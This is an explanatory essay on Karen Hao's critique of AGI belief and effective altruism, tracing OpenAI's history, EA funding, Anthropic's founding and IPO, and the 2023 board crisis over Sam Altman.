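# Karen Hao's critique of AGI belief, "boomers and doomers" and effective altruism

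## Hao's first reporting on OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

Karen Hao is an American journalist and the author of *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She argues that the people racing to build human-level AI believe it is possible and will arrive soon, and that this belief is closer to religion than to science. Some expect the technology to bring utopia, and others expect it to end humanity. Hao says both groups conclude that they must be the ones to control it, and so both help to keep it under the control of a few people.

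Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future. "Doomers" and "boomers" both believe AGI is coming, but doomers think it may destroy humanity, while boomers think it will bring abundance and want to build it fast. Hao borrowed both words from Silicon Valley, and "boomer" here doesn't refer to the postwar generation. In *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, a Democracy Now! interview recorded in May 2025, she described the two camps as factions of one "AGI religion".

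Hao studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked briefly at a technology startup before turning to journalism (Cadwalladr, 2026). She covered AI for *MIT Technology Review* from 2018 to 2022, reported on Chinese technology for *The Wall Street Journal* until 2023, and then wrote for *The Atlantic*. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020) was, by her account, the first profile of the company by any journalist. Penguin Random House's sales copy for her book describes a reporter who at first thought OpenAI "were the good guys". The publisher has a commercial reason to present a change of heart, but the description is still relevant to the profile because some early readers accused Hao of setting out to do damage.

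### A nonprofit that needed money

Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 with Elon Musk and others. Its backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality*, Hao described the goal in more competitive terms, writing that OpenAI wanted to be the first to create AGI so that it could develop the technology safely and spread the benefits evenly.

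In the Democracy Now! interview, Hao said OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit for strategic reasons. Google already employed much of the best AI talent, and Altman was late to the field and could not outspend it. He needed another way to attract researchers and public goodwill, and a nonprofit with a compelling mission provided one. In *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview (Hendrix, 2025), she added that OpenAI fashioned itself as "an anti-DeepMind, an anti-Google". DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had talked about building AGI for years, but according to Hao it had not treated the goal as a race that demanded enormous scale.

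This is a claim about Altman's motives, and he would not speak to Hao for the book. It fits the circumstances of 2015 well enough, but so does the possibility that he believed in the mission and also noticed that it helped with hiring.

OpenAI soon ran short of money. In early 2019 it set up a profit-making arm under the nonprofit and capped investors' returns at a hundred times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said this "capped profit" structure would bring in the revenue it needed for research while keeping it true to its mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

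OpenAI later described the same pressure that Hao did. At a company event, a speaker for OpenAI said of data centres and infrastructure that "you need a lot more compute than we originally thought", and gave that as the reason the business changed again in 2025, becoming a public benefit corporation (a company that must balance a social mission against its shareholders' interests). Hao and OpenAI disagree about what happened to the mission. A biography of Altman in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026) says that the nonprofit and the original charter still govern the company. Hao thinks the founding ideals had begun to erode by the time she first visited.

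### Three days in the office

Hao spent three days at OpenAI's San Francisco office in 2019. She also conducted nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. *MIT Technology Review* published the resulting article in February 2020.

Hao opened the piece by describing a vote OpenAI's employees held every year on when AGI would arrive, mostly as a fun way to bond. Their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that it would arrive within 15 years, while the wider field still debated whether human-like autonomous systems were possible. She then presented her main finding, "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates" in private.

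Hao compared three of OpenAI's public values with what she had seen and heard. The company said it valued transparency, but she found it "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and with protecting its image. Many of the people she interviewed insisted on anonymity because they weren't authorised to speak or feared retaliation. Their fear is some evidence of a secretive workplace, but their anonymity means readers cannot tell who said what or whether any of them had a grudge.

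In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It released the full model later that year. Critics took the episode as a sign that the lab was becoming less open or was seeking publicity. People who were there still argue about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way".

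Hao reported that OpenAI had let "a fierce competitiveness" erode its founding ideals, including collaboration. This is perhaps her least surprising finding, because an organisation trying to reach AGI first has a reason to keep its results to itself, whatever it publishes about cooperation.

The last contrast concerned money. Hao recalled in 2025 that OpenAI professed no commercial intent, yet it had just taken $1 billion from Microsoft and seemed likely to develop such an intent quickly. OpenAI had hidden less than this contrast implies, since it had announced both the profit-making arm and the investment. Hao added a forecast of where they would lead, and it held up. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review of Hao's book, Deck (2025) credits the profile with anticipating the company's "creep toward commercialization" while it was still presenting itself as an idealistic research nonprofit.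 OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than three years after the profile appeared.

### How readers and OpenAI took it

Some of the sharpest early criticism of Hao's article came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and that counts AI among the main existential risks. In a discussion on their forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one participant endorsed Rao Kambhampati's view that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Kambhampati is a former president of the main American association of AI researchers and had himself criticized OpenAI in the past. Another participant wrote that Hao had stabbed the company in the back and that nobody should trust her in future.

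Others in the same discussion accepted some of the criticism. One found the article's tone more accusing than its content but called its two main criticisms clear and fairly reasonable. This commenter argued that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness even if the lab has changed its charter, because most people never read the charter. The commenter also thought the lab's announcements read like hype. They agreed with the decision to hold back GPT-2 but thought OpenAI had presented the model as too dangerous and powerful to release, and had written about the Microsoft deal as though it were promising the world an AGI. Someone replied that critics made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars.

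These readers were largely sympathetic to OpenAI's aims, so their concessions carry some weight. They mostly objected to Hao's tone and to how much significance she gave the facts, and nobody in the exchange identified a factual error in her reporting.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) discussed OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in 2018. According to The Next Web, the lab tied employees' pay to the charter, and Hao had heard it recited "like scripture". The site's headline writers concluded that the charter had taken on "a quasi-religious quality". Hao used the same adjective in 2025 for belief in AGI as a whole, so the comparison now central to her critique was already being made within a day or so of her first article.

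Hao told Democracy Now! that OpenAI was deeply unhappy with the profile and refused to talk to her for three years. According to Deck, the company's communications team invited her to interview employees at headquarters while she was working on the book, then withdrew the invitation. Shortly before publication, Altman posted about forthcoming books on OpenAI, which Hao took as a swipe at hers. She told Big Think that the company had not otherwise responded to it.

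### The small group of believers

Hao has since described those early years more critically. In the Democracy Now! interview, she said that when OpenAI took up AGI as its mission, scientists "really looked down on this term". By her account, the lab therefore could not recruit from the whole field and took in "a small group of self-identified AGI believers", who could define the term in whatever way was most convenient for them because it had no settled meaning.

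Hao had made part of this argument earlier, in a 2023 interview, Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*. She recalled a joke from her first years covering the company that if you asked OpenAI employees what AGI is, each would give a different answer. She said a mission built on such a vague word is "really vulnerable to ideological interpretation". In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she attributed the vagueness to the lack of scientific consensus on what intelligence is.

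The story about recruitment is plausible, and the annual vote offers some support for it. Half the lab's staff expected AGI within 15 years, while researchers elsewhere in the field doubted it was possible. But the joke makes the vote harder to interpret, because if every employee meant something different by AGI, they were not all forecasting the same event. The result would then be better evidence of the office's mood than of a shared doctrine. DeepMind's earlier interest in AGI also counts against the view that it was a fringe idea only OpenAI was willing to adopt.

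The way OpenAI gathered its staff also doesn't tell us whether they were right. People who think a goal is reachable tend to join the lab pursuing it, whether that lab is a sound research programme or a sect. Hao made a stronger claim in May 2025, that "there's no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI", so confidence in it can only be belief. In a post marking its first ten years, OpenAI cited an AI that beats most of the smartest people at the most difficult intellectual competitions, and called it "almost certain" that it would build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within ten more. Winning competitions is much less than doing most economically valuable work, but it is still evidence, of a kind OpenAI didn't have when its employees were betting on AGI in 2019.

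### Altman on companies and religions

Hao opens *Empire of AI* with a short blog post by Altman, which she dates to 2013. People now often cite it to support the religious reading of OpenAI, and they often confuse who said what in it.

Altman's *Successful people* opens with a saying that successful people create companies, more successful people create countries, and "the most successful people create religions". Altman had heard it from Qi Lu, a technology executive, and did not know where it came from. He wrote that it had made him think about founders. In his view, the best of them don't start out wanting a company. They want to create "something closer to a religion", and eventually find that a company is the easiest way to do it. He thought this was most of the reason big companies generally don't come from pivots (abrupt changes of business plan).

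When Hao retells Altman's post aloud, she simplifies it slightly. In the Democracy Now! interview, she said Altman had reflected that "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". In the post, Altman was describing what he thought drove unusually successful founders, and he hedged the comparison. Hao's paraphrase drops the hedge and makes his observation sound like advice.

If the date is right, Altman wrote the post about two years before OpenAI existed, so he could not have been describing a plan for that company. The post does show that he had thought about how a mission binds people to an enterprise, which supports Hao's account of why he chose a nonprofit. It doesn't show whether he believed in the mission himself.

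### What the book rests on

Hao's book draws on far more reporting than her three days in OpenAI's office. Hendrix lists about 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with correspondence, documents and seven years of reporting. More than 90 of the interviewees were current or former OpenAI executives and employees. Another 40 or so had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or the data company Scale AI. The remaining half or so came from outside these firms, including data workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile. Deck notes that Hao also used company memos and Slack messages.

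Ninety insiders are good witnesses to events. For example, Deck mentions that at two separate retreats, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. A company retreat has many witnesses, who could easily correct a reporter who got the scene wrong.

Motives are harder to establish. Employees who talk to a journalist their company has shunned are not a random sample of its staff, and they too are guessing when they explain what Altman really wanted, although they were closer to events. Hao told Hendrix that some of her sources love Altman and some hate him, which partly guards against hearing only from the disappointed. Interviews can't settle whether AGI is possible or how soon it might come, because employees can report only what they and their colleagues believed.

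In the same conversation, Hao said that a data centre Google had planned in Chile would have used more than a thousand times as much water as the local residents. After readers checked the figures, she corrected her book in December 2025. An error in a government document had inflated the comparison by a factor of 1,000. The mistake was not in her reporting on OpenAI's offices, which depends much less on arithmetic.

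In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published its own investigation, which provides a partial check on that reporting. According to Tech Brew's summary, the magazine used memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he led safety work at OpenAI. Like Hao, the magazine concluded that the company had abandoned its founding commitments as it grew. Documents written at the time avoid the memory errors that can affect interviews. But Sutskever and Amodei both fell out with Altman, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

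## How effective altruism reached OpenAI and Anthropic, 2011 to 2022

Many of the people who worked on safety in OpenAI's early years were effective altruists. Hao explains how they came to work there in the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*, *Gods and Demons*. She writes that effective altruism (EA) came from Britain and was "the perfect Silicon Valley ideology" because it offered tech workers a rigorous way to improve the world while they focused on the far future. She contrasts this focus with the poverty she used to walk past in San Francisco on her way to a startup job.

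### The earn-to-give sum

Effective altruists compare options by their expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives on this measure, so it ranks above saving 50 lives for certain.

Hao's main example of where this can lead is William MacAskill's argument that a graduate can usually do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the pay than by working for a charity. MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, made the argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), when he was a doctoral student. He later became a philosophy professor at Oxford. His followers shortened the advice to "earn to give".

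In Hao's summary, MacAskill supposed that a graduate who donated instead of working for a charity could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. If an ordinary charity worker does one unit of good, those two workers do 2 × 10 = 20. He also supposed that half the good the graduate would have done in the charity job would have happened anyway, because the charity would have hired someone else. Taking the job therefore adds only 0.5 units, so donating does 20 / 0.5 = 40 times as much good.

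Hao calls these numbers arbitrary. MacAskill called them a conservative guess, but he gave more support for two of them than her summary suggests. The "two" comes from an imagined graduate, Sophie, who earns $150,000 a year and gives away $100,000, enough to pay two charity workers $50,000 each. He supported the "ten" with research finding that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. He gave the least support for the half. In his own illustration, Sophie's replacement would save nine lives for every ten of hers, which would raise the ratio from 40 to 200.

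The weak point in the calculation is the factor of ten, which compares the best charities a donor can find with whatever charity offers Sophie a job. If one of the best charities would hire her, that factor disappears and the ratio falls to 4. The calculation also depends on whether donors reach the high salary and keep giving. MacAskill conceded in a footnote that the gap in median earnings might be less than threefold, because a few people at the top pull up the average. A movement that follows this reasoning will expect much of its money to come from a handful of very rich people.

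Hao also attaches the figure of 40 to the wrong claim. She presents it as a case for taking "a more morally ambiguous job", but MacAskill calculated it for "morally innocuous" careers such as engineering, pharmacy and flying planes. He also defended some controversial jobs, such as those in petrochemicals or commodity speculation, arguing that somebody else would do them anyway or that the worker doesn't intend the harm. That part of the paper is easier to object to, but it gives no multiplier. In a post on the Petrie-Flom Center's blog the same week, *Which field of law should you go into* (2013), he added that his considerations weren't decisive for everyone.

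Hao's description of EA as fervently capitalist and libertarian fits its donors better than it fits MacAskill's paper. His model of integrity is Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to pay for Marx's research.

### How rogue AI joined malaria on the list

EA's founders also devised three tests for choosing a cause. A problem should be large in scale, tractable (people can make progress on it with the time and money they spend) and unfairly neglected. MacAskill (2018) applied these tests in *What are the most important moral problems of our time?*, a TED talk that Hao quotes, and arrived at global health, factory farming and existential risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI.

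Malaria ranks well as a cause because bed nets are cheap and work. Factory farming ranks well because it affects billions of animals and reforms cost pennies per animal. The case for reducing existential risk depends much more on scale. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. If future generations count too, the total grows with one's guess about how long humanity could last. Researchers can count malaria deaths in a trial, but they can't test how much a grant reduced the risk of extinction, so an error about tractability could go unnoticed for decades.

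Hao says such risks make the list "no matter how improbable" they are, but many effective altruists don't think an AI disaster is improbable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, long the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work, and announced his departure in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. Someone who accepts that figure doesn't need trillions of future people to justify working on the problem. The disagreement is then about whether the probability is right, and multiplying it by the number of lives at stake doesn't make it more reliable.

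### The grant and the board seat

Holden Karnofsky left the hedge fund Bridgewater in 2007 and founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were using to give away most of their fortune. The partnership, later named Open Philanthropy, became independent in June 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

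In the chapter, Hao traces this money into AI safety in general but doesn't mention its most direct link to OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI might matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks.

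One passage in Open Philanthropy's account of its grant to OpenAI supports Hao's view that fear of AI can lead people to favour tighter control of it. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed, because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, two years before GPT-2, OpenAI had published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. By Open Philanthropy's account, this shift came before the grant, so the passage doesn't prove that the grant changed OpenAI's mind.

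On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for disclosing this, but it still granted $30 million to OpenAI, where its director's housemates worked.

Some contemporaries thought the money bought little. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined but was small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. He concluded that OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement. In an EA Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant recalled that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. The discussion also includes an argument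 that the grant did not create OpenAI, and a defence of Karnofsky for making room for safety concerns on the board, with the admission that his influence was hard to establish. Hoffman's explanation fits these recollections and implies that the seat mattered more than the cash. EA-linked directors still sat on the board in 2023.

### Why the Amodeis left

Hao calls the split at OpenAI "The Divorce", and *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) dates it to December 2020. Dario Amodei led the group that left, which included Daniela Amodei and five colleagues. In Hao's account, he took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation and thought Altman did not. He objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. This behaviour might have seemed ordinary in another chief executive, but it looked to him like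 a danger to humanity.

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees give much the same explanation. They said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and should not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman also clashed personally. Anthropic says its purpose is to start a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too.

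A report by The Information, available in Chinese as Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), adds that Amodei had long feared Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. While OpenAI still encouraged staff to share research, he pushed for reviews of hazardous information and made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. Before GPT-3 was trained, his team worried that it might reach AGI, and that worry delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for months.

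In her 2020 profile, Hao attributed OpenAI's secrecy largely to competition and concern for its image. If The Information is right, some of it came from the people most worried about safety. That would weaken the view of Anthropic's founders as guardians of OpenAI's original openness, and it would fit Hao's later argument well.

Hao also points out that scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power), code generation and training on human feedback all began at OpenAI as safety projects and together produced its commercial success. Many doomers felt that Altman had co-opted their work. But they had chosen to do it at a company trying to build AGI, and Open Philanthropy had cited OpenAI's position at the front of the field as a reason to fund it.

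### The boom of 2021 and 2022

EA grew quickly after Anthropic's launch. Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to earn money to give away. At the start of 2022, he announced the FTX Future Fund, which was to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year.

According to Hao, funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. She relies on estimates by a member of the EA community and on Open Philanthropy's data. She credits the rise largely to Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, but the Future Fund didn't exist in 2021, so it cannot explain that year's increase. The totals were small for the industry, because Microsoft had put ten times as much into OpenAI in a single deal.

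Investors close to EA helped to create Anthropic, a leading AI company, as well as a field of research into the dangers of such companies. Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile Chinese history of Anthropic, names Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in the company's first round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had earlier funded the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022.

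Hao writes that EA and AI safety forums also encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to influence the companies from inside. The newcomers brought terms such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe. Nolan confirms that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from EA.

### Insularity, misconduct and FTX

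Hao accuses EA of abandoning the independent thinking it claimed to value. She writes that in Silicon Valley its members largely worked, lived and slept with one another, and the promise of jobs and grants drew newcomers into a wider set of dogmas. She says this closeness, combined with the tech industry's sexism, led to growing allegations of sexual harassment and abuse.

The living arrangements that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 support the charge of insularity, at least among the leaders. Hao gives no cases or numbers for the misconduct charge in the chapter, so readers cannot tell from it whether abuse was more common in EA than in the rest of an industry she also calls sexist.

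Effective altruists have partly conceded the point about insularity. In 2013, MacAskill recommended that people in high-paying jobs join a community of like-minded people to make burnout less likely, but such a community can also shield its members from criticism. Carlsmith lists group-think among the downsides of gathering so many safety researchers at Anthropic. In a discussion of his post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee named social environment and the desire to belong to an inner ring as sources of personal bias, and thought both mattered far more than money.

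FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud and sentenced to 25 years in prison. Hao reports that many saw his fall as a symptom of rot in the movement. MacAskill answered that EA had stressed honesty and integrity for years, and that Bankman-Fried had ignored this if he had misused customers' money. The 2013 paper gives MacAskill some support, because in it he ruled out "reprehensible" careers, which are typically illegal, partly because donating money earned in them risked "sullying the whole idea".

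Émile Torres (2026), a longstanding critic of EA, thinks the movement was much more deeply involved with Bankman-Fried. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* points out that he spent a year working at MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism, and that MacAskill tried in early 2022 to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. Torres also accuses EA's leaders of falsely portraying Bankman-Fried as living modestly.

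MacAskill had suggested that high earners could resist corruption by announcing their plans to give, so that backing out would embarrass them. Bankman-Fried made such a promise, and it helped make him famous and trusted. His fraud counts against that safeguard, but it doesn't refute MacAskill's arithmetic, and MacAskill never recommended fraud.

### The accelerationists

Hao says EA fell out of fashion in the tech industry as quickly as it had caught on. She then describes the reaction against it, effective accelerationism (e/acc), which began largely as a joke at EA's expense. Its followers came to believe that technological progress is always good and that people have a moral duty to make it as fast as possible. People were already using the name on Twitter in mid-2022, months before FTX failed, so the scandal helped e/acc but didn't cause it. Its best-known advocate, the physicist Guillaume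 Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos".

*Gods and Demons* places Amodei between the extremes. Hao describes him as wanting to speed up AI's development but restrain its adoption, whereas e/acc wanted both to go as fast as possible. Some people in the industry thought Anthropic represented the doomers and OpenAI the boomers. Others thought the two camps were fighting within OpenAI. Hao later claims that the rivals preach from one bible, and Amodei's position shows how someone could fear AI and still build it quickly.

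### Anthropic and EA since the collapse

Anthropic's leaders have since distanced themselves from the label. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes Dario Amodei saying in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela Amodei called EA "a bit of an outdated term" and said she didn't identify with it. Shultz contrasts this with the website for her 2017 wedding to Karnofsky, which described both as excited about effective altruism. He also cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario's involvement with GiveWell to 2008. The Amodeis may have outgrown the movement, but Hao's narrower claim, that EA's networks and values would outlast the label, has held up well.

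Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too. He argues that if the company withdrew, rivals who don't believe in the risks would be more likely to win. Carlsmith joined in November 2025 to help write the document describing how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He has more misgivings, but thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because an AI company can test safety methods, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thinks an individual's safety work there could be worthwhile even if he is wrong about the company.

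Carlsmith weighs this against the danger of adding to the race, the pressure on employees' opinions and public statements, and the risk that his presence makes outsiders trust the company too much. He also says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world wouldn't let Anthropic or its competitors build superintelligence with current knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may do it anyway. Hao attacks this reasoning when companies use it to keep control. Unlike the people she describes, Carlsmith would prefer enforceable limits on everyone, including his employer.

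Readers pressed Carlsmith about money, and one argued that a person who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't own shares that would lose value if the answer were no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to take the shares for now, partly so that he could donate money and partly for his own security and his family.

Those shares became far more valuable when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. d'Ancona's total of $390 billion also includes employees' pledges and the company's matching contributions, and uses the higher price at which trading opened.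 By 28 November, according to Nolan, Anthropic's value had fallen towards $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, still hundreds of times what EA-backed AI safety research received in 2021.

The same wealth has strained the old alliance. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the day it went public, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned over safety in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. With employees' votes, they can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern it. Hao complains that a few people hold control, and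 these voting rights are stronger evidence for that than anyone's past donations to GiveWell.

It is still uncertain how much of the money will go to EA causes. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expected a movement still recovering from FTX to receive a very large sum, but a promise to give to charity doesn't commit the donor to funding AI safety. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

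## The OpenAI board crisis, from the first reports in 2023 to the 2026 trial

On 16 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of them had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The other two were Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and had no comparable ties. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the remaining seats.

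The board announced the firing the next day and said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he left the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave. By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

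Some commentators, such as The Daily Beast, immediately blamed AI doomerism. Hao's argument depends heavily on whether they were right, because the crisis is her best example of boomers and doomers fighting over AI. If the board simply fired a chief executive who had misled it, the same thing could have happened at a company where nobody believed in AGI.

### Ten employees and two factions

Hao was already working on her book when the news broke. On 19 November she and Charlie Warzel published *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* in The Atlantic, drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees. The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* quotes their main claim, that the firing was the "culmination of a power struggle" between two ideological extremes. One side, rooted in Silicon Valley's techno-optimism, wanted to sell products quickly, while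 the other feared that AI was an existential risk and wanted to control it with extreme caution.

Three days later Hao explained the split to Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. She said that OpenAI's mix of nonprofit and business had attracted two kinds of recruit. Some were excited about building products, and others joined because they believed the nonprofit could halt the business if it had to. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, the first group saw how much money the technology could make and pushed to launch more products. The second saw people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and felt their fears were justified. Altman and Brockman, who had startup backgrounds, backed the first group, while Sutskever increasingly sided with the second.

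Hendrix then asked whether anyone yet knew exactly why the board had fired Altman. Hao replied that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". She couldn't say whether Sutskever had started the move or only delivered the message. Her ten sources could describe the factions because they worked among them, but the board hadn't told employees its reasons. The article is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was divided, but much weaker evidence that the division caused the firing.

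OpenAI's leaders also gave conflicting hints about why the board had fired Altman. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, Sutskever told staff that the board had acted to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Later the same day, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed poor communication.

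Employees who weren't boomers also had reasons to sign the letter. Hao told Big Think that staff were furious because the board wouldn't explain itself, and that much of their pay was in shares that would be worthless if OpenAI collapsed. Some had bought houses counting on that income, and others needed their jobs to stay in the country. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, also signed. She later testified that she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

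### The bunker and the safety reviews

In May 2025 The Atlantic published an article adapted from *Empire of AI*, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. The article begins in the summer of 2023, with Sutskever telling a group of new researchers what would happen "once we all get into the bunker". When a researcher asked what bunker he meant, Sutskever said that OpenAI would build one before it released AGI, because governments everywhere would want the technology and the company's core scientists would need protection. He said going inside would be optional. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker. The researcher said Sutskever was one of a group who believed that building AGI would bring about "a rapture".

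This is the scene that best supports Hao's claim that belief in AGI resembles religion. But it doesn't fit a story about two opposing camps, because people around Sutskever thought he was "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than he had ever been.

Hao's article also gives a more ordinary reason for the firing. Her sources said Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and making sound safety decisions impossible. Someone who only wanted to slow AI down would probably not have objected to slower research. The other directors had found that Altman was not forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft used to review new models before release. Hao writes that Altman was apparently trying to get around safety processes to move faster. Sutskever told three directors that Altman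 shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI".

In interviews, Hao has given a shorter version in which boomers and doomers fought over control of OpenAI. It leaves out most of what she had learned about Altman's conduct, the part of her account that later sworn testimony supports best.

### Sutskever under oath

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Lawyers in the case questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who had asked him for supporting screenshots. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wanted the board to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought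 Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions go away.

Most of the accusations the lawyers read out concerned management. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had pitted Murati against Daniela Amodei. He also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought that those demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. The accusation closest to AI safety was that Altman had lied about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review.

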